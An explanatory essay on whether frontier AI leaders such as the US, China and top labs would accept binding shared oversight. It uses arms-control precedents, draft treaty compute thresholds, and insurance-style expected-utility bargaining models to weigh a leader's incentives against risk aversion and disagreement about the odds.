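# Would the leaders in frontier AI accept binding joint oversight?

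## What is a binding shared oversight agreement for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, and the governments of the United States and China compete for the lead. Under a shared oversight agreement, rivals like these could inspect each other's AI development, directly or through a body they set up together. In stronger versions, they could also approve or stop that development. The agreement is binding if any party that leaves or breaks it faces legal, material or technical consequences.

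By December 2026, the leading American companies had signed only voluntary commitments, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two countries had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

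A company or state that is ahead can keep its freedom to train and release what it likes, which leaves its rivals equally free, or it can trade part of that freedom for a say in what its rivals do. President Trump, promising in September 2026 that the US government would not limit AI development, gave the lead as a reason: "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." This reasoning has some merit, because a leader probably gives up more than a laggard when oversight begins, having more secrets to show and more progress to lose. In return, it gets protection in case a rival later takes the lead. How good a trade this is depends partly on how much oversight the parties accept.

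### Inspection, consent and joint operation

The mildest arrangement is mutual inspection, in which each party lets the others inspect it but still makes all its own decisions. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how this worked under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

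In a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties used an institution's inspectors in about 47% of cases, because hundreds of states can't easily organise visits to one another.

A data centre is harder to inspect than a truck. The American inspectors at Votkinsk had to recognise a missile, but an AI inspector has to judge what a system can do, because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. People who can judge that are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million.

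Joint consent requires the leader to give up more than secrecy, because each party needs permission before it starts a large training run or releases a model. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on AI sets out a detailed rule of this sort for training. Its thresholds are based on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government must report the run in advance to an international agency, include all the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse a run if it does not get enough access, and it can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes. A government that objects can only appeal against excessive delay.

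The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, except where the agency's executive council approves it by a two-thirds vote. That limit is very low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. A leader that signed this text would give up new frontier training and get no share of control over it in return. The draft's system of reports, deadlines and pause orders would work just as well with a higher limit, though, and that version is closer to what a leader might consider.

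Belfield describes a system in which national regulators use independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. Rivals who wanted joint consent would instead have to give that decision to a body in which each of them has a vote.

Under joint operation, the parties run the systems together. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI lab. Each government would have its own people inside the project, which should make some kinds of cheating harder. But this is also the form of oversight under which the leader gives up the most, because if the joint lab is the only one at the frontier, the leader has no separate lead left. Belfield's version is easier for Washington to accept but does less about rivalry, because it is a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies,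 and agreements with adversaries come only in the last of its five phases.

### What makes an agreement binding

A pledge and a binding agreement can contain the same promises, but they differ in what happens to a party that breaks them. The White House Accord that the American companies signed in September 2026 has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks a pledge may damage its reputation, but nobody can force it to keep the pledge. To make the promises binding, the parties need a contract, a statute, a treaty, a technical lock, or a combination of these.

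If one party breaks a contract, the other can sue, and a court can award damages or order the first party to do what it promised. Two AI companies could also each deposit money with a third party, who would pay one company's deposit to the other if an auditor found that the first had broken the agreement.

A statute applies to companies whether or not they agreed to it. Belfield proposes that governments require risk assessments, and eventually approval, before frontier training runs, and make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. A company that refused would lose the means to train a frontier model. Under the same proposal, states without a certified system of regulation also could not import advanced chips.

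This threat is credible because so few firms make the equipment. Belfield wrote in 2024 that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each controlled good with both civilian and nuclear uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The threat also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that AI progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing power. Big improvements in algorithms, or in training across many sites, would make the threat less credible.

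A treaty creates obligations between states under international law. Its weak point is enforcement, because no court can make a great power comply. The only penalties for breaking the treaty are sanctions or retaliation by the other parties and damage to the violator's standing.

Technical locks, the least familiar option, build the terms into machinery that a party can't easily override. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals that powers or individuals might make before AI transforms the economy, describes an extreme form. Each side would hand enforcement to AI systems that can damage the side that built them if it defects, and each would inspect the other's systems. The essay also notes a problem with this approach, which is that a state may know its own systems work but be unable to prove it to its rival.

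Less ambitious hardware may be available sooner. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report, checking limits on AI development in data centres looks possible within a few years, with serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and another data centre, which both sides have verified, to run computations without exposing private information. This equipment would reveal a breach, but stopping one would also require a way to enforce the limits, such as switching off the chips or withholding new ones.

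*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would combine several of these tools: FLOP limits on training, legal bans on dangerous research, and the tracking of chips and their use. Its authors think the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but would become less effective as AI capabilities and development methods advance.

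### Capability leads and decisive advantages

A capability lead is how far one developer or state is ahead in AI ability, usually given in months. If a company has a six-month lead, its nearest rival can do today roughly what the company could do six months ago. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a six-month lead could be a whole generation of systems or a quarter of one.

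A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals permanently. Rivals can't close it by copying, hiring or spending more, as they can with an ordinary lead. People who take the possibility seriously often have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement so much that a modest head start could grow too large for anyone to overcome.

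How much a leader would give up for an agreement depends on whether a lead in AI can become decisive, which nobody knows. In Forethought's main example, the United States and China both understand that one of them will gain a decisive advantage unless they make a deal. In that case, whoever comes second loses nearly everything. If leads in AI instead behave like those in most industries, coming second means lower profits or some years of military weakness, and a leader would give up much less to protect itself against that.

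Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that this makes cooperation harder to discuss. But it could also make a deal worth more to Washington, because the United States could realistically lose its lead.

### What a gamble is worth

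The argument for shared oversight uses concepts from the economics of insurance. Utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a coin flip decides the race. In Forethought's version, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. The average is about 5,000 units. Suppose also that each party cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The logarithm measures utility in just this way. To base 10, the logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so the expected utility of the coin flip is:

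½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, because 10² = 100. So 100 units is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a party values as much as the gamble. The gap between 100 and the average of about 5,000 comes from risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times the certainty equivalent, so both should prefer it to the flip. This preference depends entirely on the shape of the utility curve. If a party valued every unit equally, its certainty equivalent would be the average, 5,000.5 units, and the even split would be very slightly worse than the flip.

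Forethought's example divides resources, whereas an oversight agreement divides control over how AI develops. A right to inspect a rival's data centre doesn't provide any of the 10,000 units by itself, but it becomes valuable if it stops the rival from secretly pulling ahead and taking them all. So a promise to share future resources would probably depend on some form of oversight.

### Companies and states as parties

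Companies and great powers could sign nearly identical agreements and still be in very different positions, because courts and legislatures can enforce a deal against companies, though only within limits. Forethought notes that in most common law countries a person generally cannot sign away income expected from a contract that does not yet exist, so a promise to share a future AI windfall might not be enforceable. Courts also have little power across borders, so an agreement between an American developer and a Chinese one would need help from both governments. Finally, courts can enforce a contract only while they and the state behind them are stronger than the parties, which might no longer be true if a company had a decisive strategic advantage.

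Great powers have no higher authority to appeal to. Many treaties rely on reputation and sanctions instead, but Forethought argues that these fail when the stakes are highest, because a state that could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the deal would have little to fear from either. The alternatives it considers are balanced growth with retaliation against small violations, AI systems that commit each side to the terms, an enforcer the parties build together, and a gradual merging of functions until each side depends on the other. All of them would be largely untested when the parties had to rely on them. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that such a deal between great powers is possible, though more hopeful than not.

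## Why might an actor that is ahead agree to share oversight?

In the coin flip, both sides have the same odds, so each has a clear reason to take a guaranteed half. A leader has better odds, so it gives up more by settling. But it has the same reason to settle that a homeowner has to buy fire insurance. The house probably won't burn down, and the owner loses money on average, but paying the premium is better than risking the house.

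No insurance company could cover a great power against losing an AI race, so the rivals would have to insure each other. Forethought compares this to mutual insurance, in which members pay into a pot that covers whoever suffers a loss. In its simplest example, one of two parties will end up with 100 units of resources and the other with 25, with even odds of which gets more. If utility is the square root of resources, each party's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. If they agree beforehand to split the total evenly, each is guaranteed 62.5 units, for a higher utility of about 7.9.

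### What the leader would settle for

The same method works when one side is ahead. Let p be the probability that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage if there is no deal, so that China's probability is 1 − p. The payoffs are those of the coin flip: 10,000 units for the winner (a utility of 4) and 1 for the loser (a utility of 0). The expected utility of racing for the United States is:

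p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p

China's is 4(1 − p). Raising 10 to these powers converts them back into units. So the certainty equivalent of racing is 10^(4p) for the United States and 10^(4(1−p)) for China. Each side would accept any deal that gave it more than this. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units once both have received their minimum:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
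|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

An actor with a moderate lead would accept a guaranteed amount far below what it would get on average by racing. With an 80% chance of winning, the United States would average about 8,000 units by racing, but it would accept any guaranteed amount above 1,585. Its minimum rises steeply as its lead grows. At 99%, it would want at least 91% of the total, while China would accept about 0.01%. A deal is still possible at those odds, but almost entirely on American terms.

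An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.70. The United States accepts if 4p is at most 3.70, which means p is at most about 0.92. By the same calculation, China accepts if p is at least about 0.08. Outside that range, the leader wants more than half.

The surplus is also the most that the two sides together would give up for a deal. Oversight causes losses, because inspectors need salaries, training runs start late and secrets get out. Suppose it wasted half of the total, leaving 5,000 units. Rivals with equal odds would still gain, since they need only 200 units between them. If one side had a 95% chance of winning, the two would need about 6,311 units, so no division of the remaining 5,000 could satisfy both.

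These results depend heavily on how bad it is to lose, on the assumption of logarithmic utility, and on both sides agreeing about the odds. If the winner took 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would face a surplus of about 1,530 units instead of 6,016, and a leader would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed 73%. The insurance argument is therefore much weaker for a leader who thinks that coming second would be survivable.

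### Why the surplus shrinks with time

A leader might agree with all this and still prefer to wait until it knows more. Forethought argues that waiting has a downside, whatever odds the two sides start with.

Suppose both sides estimate p rationally from the same information. Then neither can expect it to move in a particular direction, because if they thought that a 90% chance would probably become 95% next year, they would already put it above 90%. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, which means that the best forecast of its future value is its present value. But p will still move as news arrives, and a move away from even odds costs more surplus than an equal move towards them adds. This is because the surplus is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere. The second derivative is always negative:

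S″(p) = −16 (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1−p)))

For example, suppose that p is 0.90 today and that next year's news is equally likely to move it to 0.95 or 0.85. The surplus will be 3,688 if p rises and 7,484 if it falls. The average is about 5,586, which is 430 less than today's 6,016. Bigger news reduces the average surplus more. If p started at 0.50 and moved to either 0.90 or 0.10, the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 6,016 in either case.

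Economists have known about this effect since Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). *Risk sharing with private and public information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) describes the conventional view that better information about people's future incomes harms risk sharing because it removes opportunities for insurance. For example, nobody will insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Similarly, each test result that makes the winner of an AI race easier to guess leaves less uncertainty to insure against.

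The surplus shrinks with delay because the parties lose protection against news that arrives before they sign, but a later deal would still divide 10,000 units. The model leaves out what they might gain by waiting, such as better inspection technology or a wiser decision.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* concludes that such deals happen "early, or never". That is too strong for a deal between great powers. Even when the leader has a 95% chance of winning, more than a third of the total is still surplus, so the opportunity for a deal shrinks slowly before it disappears.

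### Why the leader may hold out, and what could change its mind

The total surplus is likely to shrink, but the leader cares about its own share. Suppose that whenever the two sides make a deal, each gets its minimum plus half the surplus. With p at 0.90, a deal today would give the United States 6,989 units and China 3,011. If they wait a year, the United States gets 8,154 units if p rises to 0.95 and 6,254 if p falls to 0.85, for an average of 7,204. The United States dislikes the uncertainty, but waiting is still worth as much to it as a guaranteed 7,141 units. That is more than it would get today, so it prefers to wait.

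Forethought finds that, with a fixed rule for sharing the surplus, the laggard wants to sign early and the leader has reason to hold out. The minimum the leader will accept rises faster and faster as its odds improve. Good news raises the American minimum by about 2,330 units, while equally bad news lowers it by only about 1,470, so waiting tends to shrink the surplus. China would lose half of whatever surplus disappears, and its own minimum is tiny in both cases, so it has almost nothing to gain from a stronger bargaining position. For China, waiting is worth 2,630 guaranteed units, compared with the 3,011 it could have today.

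The laggard can respond by offering more. In this example, waiting is worth 7,141 units to the United States and 2,630 to China, a total of 9,771. A deal today divides 10,000, which leaves 229 units to make both sides better off. If China offered 7,200 units now and kept 2,800, both would do better than by waiting. Forethought bases this step on the Coase theorem, which says that parties will find any deal that benefits them both if they can bargain without cost and rely on the result.

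An oversight agreement might give the leader its extra share as additional votes or a higher limit on its own training runs. Either arrangement would have to leave the laggard with real protection, or the laggard would get nothing in return for its concession.

However, the leader gains little by making such an offer now rather than waiting. In this example, a deal today beats racing by 6,016 units but beats a deal next year by only 229, about 2% of the total. A small disagreement about the odds, or a legislature that refuses to reward a rival, could erase that advantage over waiting. If the year's news could instead move p to 0.99 or 0.81, the advantage would be about 1,160 units. So in this model, a leader has a strong reason to make a deal at some point, but a strong reason to make it soon only if it expects the odds to change a lot.

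### What oversight must do to count as insurance

Oversight doesn't distribute resources, so it works as insurance only if it stops either side from taking everything. It doesn't have to make the two sides equal, because a party that keeps 1,000 units, a tenth of the total, has a utility of 3, compared with 4 for winning everything. The leader could therefore stay well ahead, and the laggard would still avoid most of the loss it fears, as long as the lead could never become decisive.

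Some kinds of oversight meet this standard better than others. Inspection can alert a rival that the leader is about to break away, but this helps only if the rival has the time and means to respond. A right to veto large training runs could prevent the breakaway if the dangerous work needs such runs and nobody can hide them. In a joint lab, neither side has a separate frontier project to break away with, but one side might try to seize the shared project.

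Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to take power, finds the risk especially significant if one project has much more powerful capabilities than its competitors. Its proposed countermeasures include greater transparency, wider distribution of decision-making authority and shared access to AI capabilities. Shared access would do the most to keep a gap from becoming decisive, because the laggard could use the leader's systems to defend itself, but it is probably also the hardest of these measures for a leader to accept.

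Oversight that sometimes fails can still be worth having. If a failure put both sides back in the race with their old odds of winning, a leader who liked the deal would lose nothing by trying it. But if the leader slows down or reveals its secrets under the deal, the rival could then cheat and win everything.

Suppose that an agreement gives each side 5,000 units unless this disaster happens, and that its probability is q. The leader's expected utility under the agreement is 3.70 × (1 − q), and it will sign only if this is more than 4p, where p is its chance of winning. A party with even odds could tolerate a 46% chance of disaster, a leader with an 80% chance of winning about 13%, and one with a 90% chance less than 3%. The 90% leader could tolerate about 9% if the agreement gave it 9,000 units. Still, the further ahead a leader is, the more reliable the oversight has to be, and no agreement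 of this kind has a record from which to estimate q.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will benefit

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered someone who must choose between social arrangements while having an equal chance of ending up in any person's place. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that a rational chooser would rank the arrangements by the mean of everyone's utilities. The coin flip between the United States and China is a two-party case of this choice. The mean utility is 2 if one side has everything and 3.7 if they split the total evenly.

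In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls popularized a similar device, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own class or talents. He thought they would follow the maximin rule and pick the arrangement in which the worst-off position is best. A leader who followed maximin in an AI race would choose a guaranteed 2 units over a 99% chance of winning 10,000, because the worst outcome of racing is 1 unit. Governments seem very unlikely to be that cautious.

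Real leaders are behind neither of these veils, because they know who they are and roughly how far ahead they are. Forethought acknowledges that the parties to an AI deal would be only partly behind a veil. It expects deals made under more equal uncertainty to come closer to what is best for everyone overall, and later deals to depend more on what each side could threaten.

The economist James Buchanan's version of the idea suits this situation better. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) contrasts it with Rawls's because Buchanan relies on people's actual uncertainty about their future circumstances instead of a formal veil. With Geoffrey Brennan, he argued that people who know exactly who they are can still be unsure how a rule will affect them if it covers many cases and lasts a long time. For instance, a dairy farmer will fight a cut in milk subsidies but might support a rule against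 government interference in any prices, because the rule's effect on the farm's income is harder to predict.

An oversight agreement could require whichever country is ahead to admit the other side's inspectors for as long as the agreement lasts. If China demanded that the United States open its data centres today, the burden would clearly fall on the United States, whereas the general rule might bind China in five years' time. But that would reassure an American government only if it thought China could overtake the United States before the American lead became decisive.

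Brennan and Buchanan also thought that people who are unsure of their position concentrate on avoiding disaster. In their example, a community picks one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Almost everyone would reject this scheme, because they could lose far more under such a ruler than they would gain by being one. A race for a decisive advantage is similar, except that there are fewer contenders and the leader is more likely to win than anyone else.

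The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that most people would rather be sure of one galaxy's worth of resources than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his case for starting to collaborate early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. The closer the frontrunner gets to superintelligence, the less self-interested reason it has to join. But Bostrom also saw that a formal worldwide collaboration would be hard to set up before many people took superintelligence seriously.

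He proposed starting with a moral norm, the "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for everyone's benefit and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Laws and treaties could make it specific later. In the meantime, companies could promise to share any profits above an enormous threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. Signing would cost a company almost nothing, because its profits would be so unlikely to reach the threshold. The promise becomes expensive only when a company starts to look like the winner, and that is also when the company would most want to get out of it.

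Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being fairly easy to improve. If building it takes long, incremental work, a highly secretive international project makes less sense. Slow progress would probably weaken the insurance argument too, because rivals would have time to catch up and falling behind would do them less harm. Fast progress would strengthen the argument but leave less time to act on it. Governments would have to sign after they had begun to take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously but before they could tell who would get it, and that period could be very short.

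## How risk-averse must the parties be, and how far must they agree about the odds?

In Forethought's model, both sides have a logarithmic utility curve and the same estimate of who will win. A company or government that is less risk-averse, or that overrates its own chances, will want more in return for giving up the race, which can leave too little to satisfy both sides.

### How much risk aversion a deal needs

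Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra resources falls as a party gets richer. If it is 2, a party whose holdings grow by 1% values the next unit about 2% less. At 0, every unit is worth the same, and at 1, utility is logarithmic. The table varies only relative risk aversion and keeps the stakes of the coin flip at 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser. Like all the calculations below, it is an illustration and doesn't estimate anything real.

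| Relative risk aversion | Utility of r units | Surplus at even odds | Surplus if the leader has a 90% chance | Leader refuses an even split above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | none | none | 50% |
| 0.5 | √r | 4,900 | 1,763 | 70% |
| 1 | log r | 9,800 | 6,016 | 92% |
| 2 | −1/r | 9,996 | 9,989 | 99.99% |

With linear utility, the two sides' minimums always add up to 10,001 units, one more than there is to divide, so neither gains from insurance. With square-root utility, winning has a utility of 100 and losing a utility of 1. A leader with a 90% chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1, so it would need 90.1², or about 8,118 units, to settle. The laggard would need about 119.

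Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from consumption data. After correcting for publication bias, which inflates the published figures, they found a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. These results make the logarithm look like a fair or even a low guess for real people. But consumption doesn't normally rise or fall ten-thousandfold, and nobody has measured the risk aversion of a great power this way.

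A deal is possible even if only one party is cautious because, as Forethought points out, a party that minds risk less can sell insurance to one that minds it more. But the leader's caution matters much more than the laggard's. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning. If only the laggard has logarithmic utility and the leader is risk-neutral, the leader wants at least 9,000 units and the surplus is about 1,000. If only the leader has logarithmic utility, the surplus is about 5,000.

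Even two risk-neutral parties can gain from a deal if the contest is expensive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100, each of which can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. By the same logic, if an AI race cost each side 1,000 units, risk-neutral rivals would have about 2,000 units to share by avoiding it, minus the cost of oversight.

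### When both sides expect to win

If each of Fearon's states is certain of victory, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. This is a case of what political scientists call mutual optimism, which requires only that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%.

Risk-averse parties can still reach a deal when both are very optimistic about winning. If the United States and China each put their own chance at 90%, and both have logarithmic utility, each needs 3,981 units to accept a deal. Together they need 7,962 of the 10,000 units available, which leaves 2,038. At 92.5% each, they need 5,012 apiece, or 10,024 in all, so no deal is possible. With square-root utility, a deal becomes impossible once both put their chances above about 70%. With linear utility, it is impossible whenever their estimates add up to more than 100%.

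The disagreement can also be lopsided. A leader with logarithmic utility that is 99% sure of winning needs 9,120 units to accept a deal, but the laggard will take the rest if it puts its own chance of winning at no more than about 73%. So the two can disagree widely about the odds and still have a deal both would accept, provided both are that risk-averse.

These limits apply to a fixed split. Rivals who disagree about the odds could instead let the shares depend on who turns out to be ahead. Suppose the agreement gives 9,000 units to whichever side would have won the race and 1,000 to the other. Each side thinks it will probably get the 9,000, and still gets 1,000 if it is wrong. With logarithmic utility, both would prefer this to racing even if each gave itself a 98% chance of winning. With square-root utility, the limit rises from 70% to about 85%. But someone has to hold the winner to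 the terms after it knows it has won.

Rivals may also disagree about whether anyone can win decisively. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that foreign governments might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. They might also expect any American advantage to be temporary. These doubts shrink the surplus less than one might expect. Suppose both sides see only a one-in-five chance that either wins decisively, and a nine-in-ten chance that the winner would be the United States. Otherwise they expect to end up with 6,000 and 4,000 units. With logarithmic utility, the surplus is still about 3,560, because such utility gives a lot of weight to even a small chance of losing everything.

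### Why rivals can't just compare notes

Fearon, following Harsanyi, argues that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds. AI developers have different information, because each knows its own unreleased models and has to guess at its rival's. They could in principle share what they know, agree on the odds and find a bargain, but Fearon argues that each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that its rival can't prepare.

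His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, largely because it thought the weaker side wouldn't dare to fight.

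Talking alone doesn't solve this. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that "some blustering in St. Petersburg" was certain, and such warnings changed little in Berlin. If an American lab announced a secret breakthrough just before negotiations, the other parties would probably discount it in the same way.

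Fey and Ramsay (2007) dispute that mutual optimism can cause a breakdown between rational parties. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, they offer a dice game as a counterexample. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If both were willing to play with a 4 or better, Bob's agreement would tell Alice that he had at least a 4, so her own 4 could at best tie. That rules out playing with a 4, and the same reasoning then rules out a 5. Two players who both hold a 6 would only tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays. Likewise, a rational party treats a rival's willingness to fight as evidence about its strength.

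In 2011, Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that this result depends on the odd assumption that either side can impose peace on an opponent who strictly prefers war. Their model fits AI better on this point, because nobody can make a rival sign an oversight agreement, and the race continues if either side refuses.

The dice game still applies in part. Suppose the United States puts its own chance of winning at 90% and offers China 3,000 units. With logarithmic utility, China would accept as little as 3 units if it agreed about the odds. It would sincerely refuse 3,000 only if it put its own chance at about 87% or more. So if China refuses, it knows something the United States doesn't, has misjudged the race, or is bluffing to get a better offer, and the United States would have trouble telling which.

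Slantchev and Tarar also show how a bargain can fail even when both sides would have accepted some version of it. A state that doesn't know how strong its rival is can make a generous offer that any rival would accept, or a stingy one that only a weak rival would accept. Suppose the United States doesn't know whether China's chance of winning is 10% or 60%. With logarithmic utility, a weak China needs 3 units and a strong one needs 251. The generous offer gives up so little that the United States would risk the stingy one only if it thought a strong China was less than 0.5% likely. With square-root utility, a weak China needs 119 units and a strong one needs 3,648, and the United States would make the stingy offer unless it thought a strong China was at least about one-third likely. So a leader that minds risk less is also more likely to end up in a race because it offered too little.

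Fearon's two main explanations for war are private information and the possibility that a party will have reason to break its word later. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and considers the second problem more serious.

### How much companies mind risk

Economists usually treat firms as risk-neutral. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes this assumption about frontier AI developers. The usual reason is that shareholders can spread their money across firms. A pension fund with equal stakes in two rival labs gets the same share of the winner's gains whichever lab wins, so it gains nothing from having the labs insure each other. It might still support a deal that made the race cheaper.

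The people who run companies can't spread their careers in this way. Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it Safe?*, studied what managers did after new laws protected their firms from hostile takeovers. Compared with unaffected firms in the same state and industry, these firms made about a third more diversifying acquisitions, often of businesses that steadily generated cash. They also held more cash, and their share prices became less volatile. Investors disliked the acquisitions, most of which were made by the managers with the most to gain from lower risk. Panousi and Papanikolaou (2011), in *Investment, Idiosyncratic Risk, and Ownership*, similarly found that firms invested less when the risk specific to them rose, especially if their managers owned a large part of the firm.

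Stock options weaken this caution. Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* explains that they encourage executives to push the share price above a set level, which often means taking risks. Even a cautious manager may see signing as the riskier choice if investors punish a lab for slowing down, because signing would then endanger the manager's job. Trout adds that managers stay in their jobs for only a few years and answer for quarterly earnings, so they have little reason to protect the firm against rare disasters.

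Founders are probably less interested in insurance. Trout cites research finding that founders of technology start-ups are unusually optimistic, overconfident and tolerant of risk, and notes that venture capitalists reward these traits because they expect a few huge successes to pay for many failures. Idealism could have the same effect. Forethought observes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources almost linearly, because twice the resources can do nearly twice the good. A founder who wants to shape the whole future, and trusts nobody else to do it, may find a guaranteed half unattractive.

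Limited liability also encourages gambling, because it caps owners' losses at what they have invested but doesn't cap their gains. Trout asked in 2025 which AI firms could not pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay, and many start-ups plausibly couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI. But he concluded that limited liability was not the main distortion in the industry, and doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

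The kind of failure a firm fears most may matter more. Trout discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which bankruptcy costs the owners their future profits as well as their present assets. A firm that mainly fears ruin from an accident takes more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears ruin from poor profits takes too little. A start-up that loses money and depends on its next funding round fits the second description. Such a firm could see a delay imposed by an inspector as more dangerous than an all-out race.

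These considerations matter most for the leading developer. Trout compares the race to an auction, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the developer that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates their risks. The leader might therefore refuse binding oversight even if most others in the industry would gladly accept it.

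Trout is writing about accidents, however, and a developer can be relaxed about accidents but terrified of losing to a rival. That fear makes it race hardest, and should also make insurance against losing appealing. The selection effect is therefore a good reason to expect little interest in safety rules, but a weaker reason to expect a leader to refuse protection from its rivals.

### How much governments fear losing everything

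Fearon's model assumes that states are risk-averse or risk-neutral. He finds this plausible because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and a leader who loved risk would eventually lose the state, like a compulsive gambler. He allows that Hitler may have been such a leader.

Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, is less comforting. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, that losses hurt more than equal gains please, and that people facing a loss will often gamble to avoid it. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) gives the classic estimates: a gain of x is worth x^0.88, and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. These estimates came from 25 graduate students at one elite American university,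 though a later review gathered 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles.

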